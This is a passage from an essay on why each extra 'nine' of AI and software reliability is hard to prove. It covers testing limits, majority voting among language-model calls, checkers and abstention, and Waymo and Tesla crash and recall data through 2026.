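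Both 1993 papers concluded that testing could not establish reliability at this level before a system went into service, and Littlewood and Strigini added that combining tests with other kinds of evidence would still fall short. People later quoted their paper as setting a fixed numerical limit on what could be proved. Littlewood and Strigini reject that reading in their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They say they had shown how much failure-free operation a given claim requires, and left readers to judge whether that much was feasible.

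Repairs make reliability still harder to prove, because a repaired program is a new program. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can do any amount of damage, and the only apparent way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the software for a long time afterwards. A company that updates its software every month may have years of data about earlier versions and very little about the one in use. It can count the earlier data only to the extent that it has reason to think the changes did no harm.

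### Where the mechanism can give way

One objection is that engineers often repair many failures at once, contrary to the assumption that repairing one fault leaves the others unchanged. Take Koopman's car with 100,000 kinds of surprise. If each repair also fixed 999 related kinds, the car would have 100 groups of surprises, each appearing once in 100 million miles, and it would gain 4.3 nines from the same billion miles of testing. If each repair also fixed 99 related kinds, the car would gain a little over 0.4 of a nine. So the length of the tail depends on how many related kinds each repair fixes, as well as on how many kinds of surprise there are and how rare they are.

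Koopman cites a March 2026 report in *Wired* about a school district that tried, without success, to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that unwanted behaviour is hard to remove from a system trained as a single network, from camera image to steering. One case can't show how well repairs usually generalise, but it is evidence against assuming that training on more examples of a problem will fix it.

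Reliability can be worse than the simple model suggests, because engineers may misdiagnose a fault or add a new one while repairing the old. The model assumes that every repair succeeds the first time. Bishop and Bloomfield show that if each fault must fail *d* times before anyone repairs it properly, the ceiling rises by a factor of *d*. Every nine then takes longer to reach, but each still takes ten times as long as the one before. A fault that a repair introduces has its own ceiling, measured from the time of the repair, so it matters little once the program has run long past that point. A large network may never get that far if its makers keep retraining it and each round can disturb behaviour that used to be correct.

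Another approach is to make exposure cheaper or faster to collect. Each nine still requires the same amount of exposure, but ten times the exposure need not cost ten times as much or take ten times as long. A thousand cars collect in a day what one car collects in nearly three years. If a fleet's total mileage grows tenfold in a year, even a 1/*t* curve gives a nine in that year. But the public may see little improvement, because a fleet that drives ten times as far each week with a tenth of the failure rate has as many failures a week as before. Koopman warns that expansion exposes more cars to more rare situations, and that this is now happening to robotaxi companies.

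Simulation makes exposure even cheaper and lets engineers produce dangerous situations on demand. O'Kelly and colleagues use importance sampling, a method that makes rare events common in the simulator and then corrects the final estimate to account for this. According to Liu and Feng, the noise in such estimates can grow exponentially with the number of variables in a scene, which is why most tests of this kind have covered only simple scenarios. Koopman raises a more basic objection in his 2018 slides, that a simulator tests only the situations somebody thought of. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, who develop simulation tools themselves, agree in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) that a simulator alone is not a solution.

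Software that doesn't have to deal with the physical world is easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that acts ten times a second needs over a million years of testing to meet their standard, but one that acts once a day needs only 1.3 years if each test takes a tenth of a second. They doubted that this would help much in practice, since slow systems usually do more computing per action and somebody still has to check each answer. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubt was now whether the test equipment and the method for deciding which answers were right could be trusted. Proof can therefore take little effort where correct answers are easy to recognise, but errors in the checking limit what can be proved, however many trials are run.

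The most far-reaching objection is that a good enough learner can handle situations it has never met. In the find-and-fix model, a fault stays until it causes a failure, but that wouldn't be true of such a learner. People can do this. At 15,000 miles a year, a driver would take more than 6,000 years to cover the 100 million miles in which Americans cause one death, so no driver can have become that safe by making fatal mistakes and correcting them. Koopman agrees that people get through unfamiliar situations by extrapolating beyond their experience, or by noticing that something feels wrong and slowing down. But he argues that machine learning has no such common sense and at best imitates it unevenly. The two sides disagree about how far trained systems generalise, and they can't settle that with the arithmetic of rare failures.

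Even a learner that generalised as well as a person would have to prove its reliability, because the rule of three applies however a system became reliable. States license new drivers after a short driving test, rather than after 275 million miles without a death, because we already know a great deal about how people drive and about how those who pass the test go on to drive. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that the limits of proof depend partly on general knowledge about the category of system. We have little such knowledge about a new kind of machine driver, so its makers have to build it up through exposure.

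## Cheaper nines: redundancy, checking and declining to answer

Engineers can cut failures without finding and repairing a system's faults. They can run an unreliable system several times, check its answers before anyone acts on them, or pass the doubtful cases to a person. These methods are the best theoretical argument against the premise that each nine takes at least as much work as the last. Under favourable conditions, a team can add several nines in an afternoon and pay only for extra computing.

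### Voting

Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, so a mistake on one attempt doesn't change the chance of a mistake on the next. If it answers the same question three times and the majority wins, the result is wrong only when at least two of the answers are wrong. The chance of that is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. Five votes reduce the error rate to 0.86%, nine to 0.09% and thirteen to 0.01%, so each additional nine takes about four more votes.

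For an odd number of votes *n* and a failure rate *f* below one half,

$$f_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} f^k (1-f)^{n-k} \le \left[4f(1-f)\right]^{n/2}$$

The bound on the right falls exponentially with the number of votes, so voting follows the equal-work rule, with computing as the work. In the long run, each further nine takes more than 110 votes if the system is right 60% of the time, four or five at 90%, and fewer than two at 99%. More reliable systems therefore need fewer votes per nine, the reverse of what the multiplying-work rule would suggest. If a system is wrong more than half the time, extra votes make the result worse.

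In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to build reliable computing machinery from unreliable parts by running copies and taking the majority result. His method allowed for failures in the parts that count the votes.

A team pays for a repair once, but it pays for voting every time someone uses the system. Taking thirteen votes multiplies the running cost by thirteen. That may not matter if each attempt is a call to a language model costing a fraction of a cent, but voting doesn't work for a task like driving across town, where the trip can't be repeated thirteen times to find a majority result. The answers also have to be comparable, so voting suits multiple-choice questions better than essays, since two good essays hardly ever match.

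### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to get a small language model through more than a million consecutive steps without a mistake. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move counted as failure.

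Their system, MAKER, makes separate calls to the model for every move. Each call contains the rules, a procedure for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current positions of the disks. The model has to return one move and the new positions. MAKER repeats the call until one answer is ahead of every other by *k* votes. If each call is right with probability *p*, and only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the chance of ending up with the wrong answer is

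$$f_k = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k}$$

If a model that is right 90% of the time votes until one answer leads by two, the error rate is 1.2%. A lead of three lowers it to 0.14%, and a lead of four to 0.015%. This method needs far fewer votes on average than taking a fixed number, because voting stops early when the answers agree. Reaching a lead of three takes 3.7 votes on average, while a simple majority needs nine votes to do slightly better.

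Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, after estimating error rates for several models on a sample of moves. Small models made about as few mistakes as more advanced ones, and GPT-4.1 mini was thousands of dollars cheaper to use than the other proprietary models. Its answers of ordinary length were wrong roughly once in 1,000 moves. At that rate, one call per move would produce about 1,000 mistakes in a full run. By the formula, a lead of two votes would give a 35% chance of a perfect run, and a lead of three would give 99.9%. The team used a lead of three, which required more than three million calls, and the run was perfect.

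The number of nines this demonstrates depends on whether errors are counted per move or per puzzle. The rule of three puts the error rate per move below about three in a million, or 5.5 nines. The one attempt at the puzzle succeeded, which rules out only success rates below 5%.

The experiment also depended on a task that people already knew how to break into small steps. The prompt gave a simple rule for every turn: move the smallest disk one peg clockwise, unless it moved last time, in which case make the only legal move that leaves it alone. A short computer program could follow the same rule. Meyerson and colleagues accept this and say they were testing whether models can carry out a strategy rather than find one. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) also describes the result as flawless execution of a known plan. Cognizant, a technology-services company that employs most of the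 team, has a commercial interest in the method.

Small steps matter because two answers count as the same vote only if they match exactly. If the model got each move right 90% of the time, the expected cost would be 2.6 times as high with ten moves per call as with one, and about 34,000 times as high with 100. In a preliminary experiment, the team let the model break up the task itself. With enough votes, it multiplied five-digit numbers correctly every time and six-digit numbers 95% of the time. But multiplication also has a well-known method, unlike most office work.

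### When copies fail together

Voting worked in the Hanoi experiment because the errors were nearly independent. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong twice. The full run had exceptions. At step 10,241, the model repeatedly misread which disk was on top of a peg, and it took 18 votes to settle the move. At least eight of those votes must have been wrong, which would essentially never happen with independent errors at a rate of one in 1,000. The wrong answers proposed the same illegal move but described the resulting positions in two different ways, which split the opposing vote and may have helped the right answer win.

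Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. One approach was to have several programmers write the same program independently and let the versions vote, an idea that Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) traces to 1978. Few people used it outside safety-critical systems, because N versions cost about N times as much as one. People have started experimenting with it again now that language models have made code cheap.

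*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately from the same requirements fail independently. According to the engineer Jack Ganssle's summary, 27 programmers each wrote a version, and each version went through a million tests. The individual programs were extremely reliable, but Knight and Leveson found that several failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict. For that particular problem, they rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Some supporters of multiversion programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

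Even a few correlated failures create an error floor, a rate below which adding copies can't reduce errors. Suppose every copy of the system that is right 90% of the time gives the same wrong answer on 1% of questions. Errors on the other questions are still independent, and a single copy is still right 90% of the time overall, but the error floor is now 1%.

| Votes | Error rate if all errors are independent | Error rate if all copies share a 1% error |
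|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 1.6% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 1.2% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 1.06% |
| 13 | 0.01% | 1.005% |

With thirteen votes, one system reaches four nines and the other just under two. No number of votes will bring the second system's error rate below 1%. But the systems perform much alike with one vote or three, so a team could easily conclude from a small trial that more votes will keep helping.

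Language models share errors of this kind. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compares 37 models on more than 12,000 difficult multiple-choice questions. All 37 got the same 160 questions wrong, about 1.3% of the total, so no vote among them could have had a lower error rate. If their errors had been independent, there would probably have been no question that all 37 missed, even if each model had missed 70% of them.

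Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer, which makes their errors harder to outvote. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed more often, even when different companies had built them. If that pattern continues, checking an answer with another company's model will become less useful as models improve.

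Some of the agreement may come from the tests themselves. If the answer key is wrong on a question, accurate models will tend to agree on the true answer, and the comparison will count this as a shared error. Random choice is also a low baseline, because some wrong options are more plausible than others.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of voting among 15 models. The best model answered 90.5% of the questions correctly (1.0 nines), but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3% (0.8 nines). At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so always picking a right answer when there was one would have given 1.8 nines. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Shared errors may not explain the whole loss, since an equal vote also lets weaker models overrule the best one.

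The legal questions and the Hanoi puzzle probably gave such different results because they produced different kinds of error. If a model can follow the Hanoi procedure but sometimes misreads a peg, another attempt will usually avoid the mistake, so voting can remove it. A model that has learned the wrong legal rule will repeat it, and other models trained on similar text may do the same, so voting won't correct it. If a tenth of a system's errors are of this second kind and shared by every copy, voting can cut the error rate by at most a factor of ten, which adds one nine.

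Proving that errors are independent is also difficult. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption when the required reliability is extremely high. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs and their errors are independent, they should fail together once in ten billion runs. By the rule of three, confirming that directly takes 30 billion runs without a joint failure. A single program with the same target would need as many, so redundancy can make a nine easier to build but does not reduce the testing needed to prove it.

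### Checking the answer

Some answers are easier to recognise than to produce. A checker can then accept or reject each attempt, and the system can keep trying until one passes. Let *p* be the share of attempts that are right and φ the share of wrong attempts that the checker accepts. If the checker accepts every right answer, the failure rate among accepted answers is

$$f = \frac{(1-p)\varphi}{p+(1-p)\varphi}$$

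If a system is right 90% of the time, a checker that accepts one in ten of its wrong answers cuts the failure rate to 1.1%, and one that accepts one in 100 cuts it to 0.11%. Each further nine in the output therefore requires another nine in the checker. This can still be worthwhile where checking an answer is easier than producing one. With a perfect checker, no wrong answers get through, and the system needs only 1.1 attempts on average to produce a right answer.

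*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) contrasts exact checkers with imperfect ones. Proof-checking software verifies every step of a formal mathematical proof, so it doesn't accept invalid proofs. Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with known answers, so they can pass a program that fails on other inputs. Language models that judge answers can also make mistakes.

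Even exact checks cover only part of what people want. A compiler confirms that a program obeys the rules of its programming language, but the program may still charge customers twice. Similarly, a proof checker can't verify that somebody translated the original problem correctly into formal notation.

Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect of imperfect checks on two collections of short programming tasks. They generated many solutions per task, kept those that passed the original unit tests, and ran them against a much larger hidden set of tests. Among these, weaker models' solutions failed the hidden tests more often. As a result, some weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, however many attempts they had. The same limit applies to any model with an imperfect checker, including newer ones, because further attempts do not make the checker stricter.

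Extra attempts can do harm. Easy tasks tend to get correct solutions early, so the tasks that need many attempts are mostly hard ones, on which a solution that passes is more likely to be wrong. When Stroebl and colleagues subtracted points for accepted but faulty programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For some weak models, it was zero if a faulty program lost more points than a correct one earned.

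A checker can also make the same mistakes as the system it checks. Kim and colleagues used models to judge other models' answers and found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves. A judge marked a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. Some judges overrated models from their own company even more.

Two studies from July 2026 measured checking in agents, and each author tested his own system. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, evaluated an AI business analyst sold by his company, Leni. It completed 91.25% of 400 spreadsheet tasks, compared with 80.25% for the underlying model alone. Separate software recalculated each spreadsheet, and a small model compared the results with the request. This check contributed only 1.5 of the 11 percentage points gained, and the other 9.5 came from better prompts and the rest of the software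 around the model.

The checker saw 40 faulty spreadsheets and flagged eight, of which the system repaired six. It raised no false alarms. If a checker catches a share *c* of errors without false alarms, and the system repairs a share *r* of those it catches, the gain in nines is

$$\Delta N = -\log_{10}(1-cr)$$

At Leni, *c* was 0.2 and *r* was 0.75, so the loop removed 15% of the errors and added 0.07 of a nine. To add a full nine, it would have had to catch and repair 90% of them.

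When Dastidar had the model that made each spreadsheet also do the comparison, the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. That fits the idea that a system is a poor judge of its own work. But it was a single run, and the small model had also been specially trained for the job, so its independence may not be why it did better.

Creadore (2026), in *From Proposal to Verified Effect*, found no gain in a pilot of his own system, Praxa. He gave an agent extra layers for planning, verification and recovery on 12 command-line tasks. The agent succeeded in 17 of 36 trials with the layers and 17 of 36 without them, but with them it used 37% more input text and 51% more output. A pilot this small could miss a useful improvement, though Creadore had no motive to understate the benefits of his own system.

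### Declining to answer

A system can also become more reliable by abstaining, which means handling only the cases it is likely to get right and leaving the rest to a person, as banks' cheque-reading machines have long done. Abstaining lowers coverage, the share of cases the system handles itself.

Suppose a program processes 10,000 invoices and gets 1,000 wrong. It gives each result a confidence score, and a clerk takes over the invoices with the lowest scores. The figures below are invented.

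| Invoices passed to the clerk | Errors among them | Invoices the program handles | Errors that remain | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 2,000 | 920 | 8,000 | 80 | 1% |
| 5,000 | 995 | 5,000 | 5 | 0.1% |

Without improving the program, the company reaches two nines on the invoices it automates by sending a fifth of all invoices to the clerk, and three nines by sending half. In the second row, the clerk spends time on 1,080 invoices that the program had right, and in the third, on 4,005. But the company can automate half of the work at three nines today, without waiting for the program to reach three nines on everything.

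All of this depends on how well the confidence score predicts errors. If the scores were unrelated to errors, the remaining invoices would still have a 10% error rate, however many went to the clerk.

Agreement between repeated answers can serve as a confidence score, but it misses shared errors. Suppose a system that is right 90% of the time gives three independent answers to a yes-or-no question, and hands the question over unless all three agree. It will answer 73% of questions, with an error rate of 0.14%. If there are 1% of questions that every copy gets wrong, it will answer 75% of questions and get 1.4% of those wrong. That is worse than the 1% floor for voting, because the system still answers all the questions that every copy gets wrong, while handing over about a quarter of the others.

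In MAKER, Meyerson and colleagues used a simpler sign of trouble, discarding answers that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, the word fragments in which models produce text. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, roughly a hundred times as often as shorter ones, but they were so rare that discarding them barely changed the average error rate. The two rules together, and especially the format rule, did reduce the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, which were the moves most likely to make the voting fail. Abstaining reduced coverage very little here, because the system could ask again.

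A test of abstention also has to count unnecessary refusals, or a system that refused everything would get a perfect score. Dastidar gave Leni's system 100 questions that contained made-up facts or methods. With one underlying model, the share it correctly rejected rose from 87% to 97% when the system first checked each premise. It then answered every one of 100 difficult but legitimate questions, which puts the rate of unnecessary refusals below about 3.6%. The legitimate questions were not written in the style of the trick questions, so the rate could be higher for legitimate questions that look suspicious.

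How cautious a system should be depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a wrong answer does *C* times as much harm as a right answer does good, and declining does neither, the system should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 1/(1 + *C*). When the harm is nine times the benefit, the limit is 10%, and when it is 999 times, the limit is 0.1%. So each tenfold rise in the harm adds about one nine to the confidence required, and usually reduces the share of cases the system can handle.

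Declining helps only if someone can take over safely. A clerk can deal with a doubtful invoice tomorrow, but a driverless car that runs into trouble in fast traffic has only a few seconds, and stopping in its lane may be as dangerous as carrying on.

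## Self-driving cars: the case the argument came from

Karpathy drew the march of nines from self-driving cars, and they are still the best place to test it. Demonstrations go back four decades, federal rules have required companies to report crashes since 2021, and a commercial driverless service now carries paying passengers. That service has a much better injury record than human drivers, but it stopped taking passengers on freeways in November 2026 because its cars kept driving into roadworks.

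### From a truck in 1986 to a public service in 2020

Carnegie Mellon had a self-driving truck in 1986, and in 1995 it sent a minivan from Pittsburgh to San Diego. A computer steered for about 98% of the nearly 2,850 miles, while two researchers worked the accelerator and brake. The 98% is a share of distance rather than a success rate, so it does not mean 1.7 nines of reliability. The researchers steered for the remaining 50 miles or so, and nobody knows how many crashes they prevented.

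The next landmarks were races run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In March 2004 no vehicle finished a desert course of about 140 miles, and the best one covered a little over seven. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. The leader's distance rose about eighteenfold in 19 months, a gain of more than 1.2 nines of per-mile reliability. One run on each of two different routes is weak evidence, but it's hard to reconcile with slow, even progress. Six teams then finished a 2007 race through mock city streets with traffic, and Google hired several of the engineers when it started its own project in 2009.

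Karpathy had his flawless ride around Palo Alto in about 2014. The company, by then called Waymo, opened driverless rides to the general public about six years later, in October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area, which has wide roads and little rain. San Francisco followed in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026).

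### Waymo at the end of 2026

Waymo operates in 15 American cities and provides over 500,000 paid rides a week, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*, published in November 2026. It provided 10,000 a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, which projected a million by early 2026 if that growth continued. Growth has been slower than that. Waymo first reported passing half a million early in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, and the November figure was still "over 500,000".

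Waymo publishes its crash rates on an online safety hub. The data cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta metropolitan areas. The hub compares Waymo's crash rates with estimated rates for human drivers in the same areas. The comparison includes crashes that were the other driver's fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Gain over humans, in nines |
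|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 1.3 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 0.7 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 0.7 |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% | 1.3 |

Waymo did this analysis itself. It counts its own crashes from the reports federal rules require and human drivers' crashes from police records, then weights the human rate towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Peer-reviewed journals have published the method, including in a study of 56.7 million miles that ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo recalls its fleet of robotaxis* describes as company-backed. The hub also cites work with the reinsurer Swiss Re that compares insurance claims, so it doesn't depend on police reports. Outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculations.

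Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that police never hear about. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The comparison also doesn't adjust for time of day, and the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. None of this looks large enough to eliminate a fivefold difference.

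The serious-injury figure has a different weakness, which is the small number of crashes behind it. Waymo says its cars had 55 fewer of these crashes than the 58 or so expected of human drivers. That leaves about three, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%. Waymo's total mileage is now close to the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation about deaths, but the hub combines deaths with serious injuries and gives no separate rate for deaths.

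### Failures per mile over time

The longest public record of one system's failure rate comes from California. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has required companies testing with a safety driver to report their mileage and disengagements, which are times when the software gave up control or the driver took over for safety. The figures below come from Waymo's annual reports. Google filed the first one.

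| Year of filing | Miles per reported disengagement | Change in nines since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | about 1,200 | |
| 2016 | about 5,100 | +0.6 |
| 2018 | about 11,000 | +0.3 |
| 2020 | about 30,000 | +0.4 |
| 2021 | about 8,000 | −0.6 |

From 2015 to 2020 Waymo gained 1.4 nines, or one every three and a half years, slower than the pace Karpathy remembered from Tesla. Nearly half the gain came in the first year. Then in 2021, as Waymo expanded its testing in San Francisco, it lost about two fifths of what it had gained. San Francisco was a harder place to drive, so the cars probably hadn't become worse.

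Disengagements are a poor measure for other reasons too. Companies decide which takeovers count as safety-related and leave out those they consider routine, and their standards differ. A cautious safety driver produces more disengagements than a relaxed one in the same car. A company can improve its figure by testing on quiet roads, and one that improves its software may show no progress if it also moves to harder roads. Once a car has no safety driver, nobody can disengage it, so the measure disappears just as reliability begins to matter most. Tesla reported almost no test miles in the years Karpathy worked there, because it treated its system as driver assistance, which the rules did not cover, so there is no public series to compare with his two or three nines.

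At the rate in the 2015 filing, one disengagement every 1,200 miles, more than 99% of ten-mile rides would have gone without one. Karpathy's perfect ride, about a year earlier, may therefore have come from a system with roughly two nines per trip, at least by Google's definition of a failure. That would be better than the one nine the argument usually assumes for a convincing demonstration, and the product was still six years away.

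Crashes are a better measure, because a company has less room to decide whether one happened. Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million driverless miles, which is too few to estimate the rate with much precision. Later reports cover far more driving.

| Driverless miles covered | Fewer serious-injury crashes | Fewer airbag crashes, any vehicle | Fewer injury crashes |
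|---|---|---|---|
| 56.7 million | 85% | | |
| 170 million | 92% | 83% | 82% |
| 220 million | 94% | 82% | 82% |
| 271.3 million | 95% | 82% | 82% |

The first row comes from eWeek's summary of the peer-reviewed study, the second from Waymo's update at 170 million miles, and the third from Waymo (2026), whose figures run to March of that year. The steady improvement in the serious-injury column may not be a measured trend. A total of about three crashes would produce all of the last three figures, so the percentage may have risen only because Waymo divided the same crashes by more miles. That would still be good news, since it would mean that 100 million miles had passed without another serious-injury crash.

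The injury column has been flat for the last 100 million miles. One likely reason is an error floor. Of roughly 180 injury crashes involving a Waymo, 88 were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles, where the reduction compared with human drivers was only 48%, against 96% at intersections. Waymo doesn't say who hit whom, but many of the 88 were presumably other drivers rear-ending a Waymo, and better software can prevent only some of those. The airbag figures fit this explanation, because crashes violent enough to set off the Waymo's own airbags are down by 95%.

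All these totals are cumulative, so later figures include early crashes, but one pair of numbers can be used to separate newer driving from older. A worked example on the safety hub lists 34 airbag crashes in the first 71.1 million miles. By 271.3 million miles there were about 80, which leaves about 46 for the later 200 million. The rate fell from 0.48 to 0.23 per million miles, a gain of 0.3 of a nine, while the human benchmark hardly moved. With so few crashes, the true gain could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 of a nine.

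If this improvement follows a power law in total mileage, the best-fitting exponent is about 0.36, and gaining a full nine would take nearly 600 times as many miles. Given the uncertainty in the two counts, the multiple could be anywhere from 75 to several million. With only two data points, the equal-work rule would fit just as well.

Changes in reporting rules and location complicate other comparisons over time. Waymo (2025) notes that federal crash-reporting rules changed in June 2025, so counts of all crashes, including scrapes, may not be comparable before and after that date. Location can matter more. Human drivers have 3.4 times as many injury crashes per mile in Waymo's San Francisco service area as in its Phoenix one, so a fleet that moved from Phoenix to San Francisco could appear to lose half a nine without any change in its driving. Waymo's own rate, however, hardly differs between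 the two cities.

No public data series supports or refutes the claim that each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. Waymo also doesn't publish how much work went into each year's improvement.

### What still goes wrong

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo drove into a flooded road in San Antonio and the water swept it into a creek. On faster roads, the software could detect standing water and slow down but still drive into it. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). The recall is a software update. As a stopgap, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its cars and changed their maps to keep them away from places likely to flood. This form of abstention lowered the risk before the fault was repaired.

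Problems in construction zones have been harder to fix. Waymo issued a recall in June after several cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into freeway construction, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. On November 5, three more drove into a construction zone in the San Francisco Bay Area. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11, and the company suspended freeway rides everywhere else. The state's DMV called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the construction zones and that its cars hit nothing.

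At the end of November, Waymo issued two recalls on the same day, each covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. One was for cars entering closed freeway lanes, and the other was for cars failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Three months earlier, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) had used an officer's hand signals as an example of a scene that the company's newer vision-language models help the car understand.

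Self-driving cars have also had repeated trouble with school buses. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 after its cars passed stopped buses in Austin, which is illegal because children may be crossing.

Waymo knew about floods, roadworks and school buses long before 2026, and buses run every school day, so these problems don't fit the usual description of the long tail as a collection of bizarre events that no engineer could foresee. These failures seem harder to fix than to find, since the construction-zone problem came back after a recall. Seven months of trouble with construction zones suggests that some faults take several attempts to fix, even at a company with plenty of data and strong reasons to hurry.

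These failures hardly affect the crash rates, because most of them hurt nobody. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, compared Waymo's crash statistics with California's finding of a hazard, and both can be right. The human benchmark on the safety hub excludes freeways, and it counts injuries and airbag deployments rather than near misses. A car that drives past a road crew without touching anyone adds nothing to either total. It would take a great many such incidents to learn how often one ends in a death, and no regulator would wait for them. Nobody has measured how often human drivers enter closed lanes, so it isn't clear whether they do it more often than robotaxis.

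Waymo's fleet drives more than four million miles a week, so a mistake that happens once every 100 million miles will happen about twice a year. Crashes involving its cars tripled in Los Angeles County in 2025, though Waymo reported fewer crashes per million miles than the year before.

### Tesla's two services

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which requires the driver to stay ready to take over, and runs a small driverless taxi service in Austin. The Next Web's *Musk says the ‘acid test’ for Tesla’s self-driving is sleeping* described both in mid-2026. By Tesla's own count, cars using the supervised system go 5.3 million miles between major collisions, compared with 660,000 for the average American driver. But Tesla's figure reflects the software and the driver together, and The Next Web reports that drivers intervene about every 25 miles on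 average. Most interventions probably prevent nothing worse than a wrong turn, but nobody outside Tesla can say how many prevented a crash.

The Austin service had 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles through February 2026, or one every 57,000 miles. The Next Web calls that four times the human rate and describes the fleet as unsupervised, but safety drivers were present for much of that mileage, from the launch in June 2025 until January 2026. The comparison with human drivers is also not quite fair, because companies must report every scrape, whereas the US road-safety regulator estimates that police never hear about 60% of the human crashes that damage only property. However, safety drivers should prevent crashes, so their presence makes the figure more worrying for Tesla. Fourteen crashes are also too few to establish a rate precisely.

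In late May 2026, Tesla had 42 vehicles authorised for driverless operation in Texas, and Waymo had 577. Musk, who first described sleeping through a journey in 2014, told investors in April that owners would not get unsupervised driving before the last quarter of 2026. He also said that the computer in about four million Teslas on the road "simply does not have the capability" for it. Tesla sold many of these cars as having the equipment for full self-driving, but their hardware sets an error floor that further work on the software cannot lower.

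### Other explanations for the delay

If adding nines was not what took the time, something else did, and there are several candidates.

For years, engineers working on self-driving cars were waiting for better methods. Patel suggested to Karpathy that a large part of the decade went into basic perception, such as teaching a car to recognise a person waving it down a side road. Neural networks began to do this well only after 2012. No amount of work on the software of 1986 would have produced a Waymo, so the years before then are little guide to how much work a nine takes with today's tools. Methods have kept changing since. Waymo's essay on its ten lessons describes an early industry that built separate modules for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights, and says the resulting system became impossible to maintain. The company has replaced it with a few large models. Some of the work on the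 old modules must have gone to waste, and it isn't obvious whether to count it as part of the work behind today's nines.

The expense of sensors and cars explains the small size of Waymo's fleet better than it explains the wait for the first driverless ride. Waymo combines cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and maps each area in detail before carrying passengers there. Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that Waymo had few cars because they were uneconomical. The journalist Timothy Lee saw supply as the problem. In late 2025, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Advancements In Self-Driving Cars*, he gave Waymo three options: keep converting an expensive Jaguar that had gone out of production, pay a 105% tariff on Chinese vehicles, or hurry a Hyundai into service. The fleet has roughly doubled since then, and in May 2026 Waymo introduced a vehicle that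 is cheaper to deploy. The limits imposed by cost and supply have therefore begun to ease, while problems with reliability continue.

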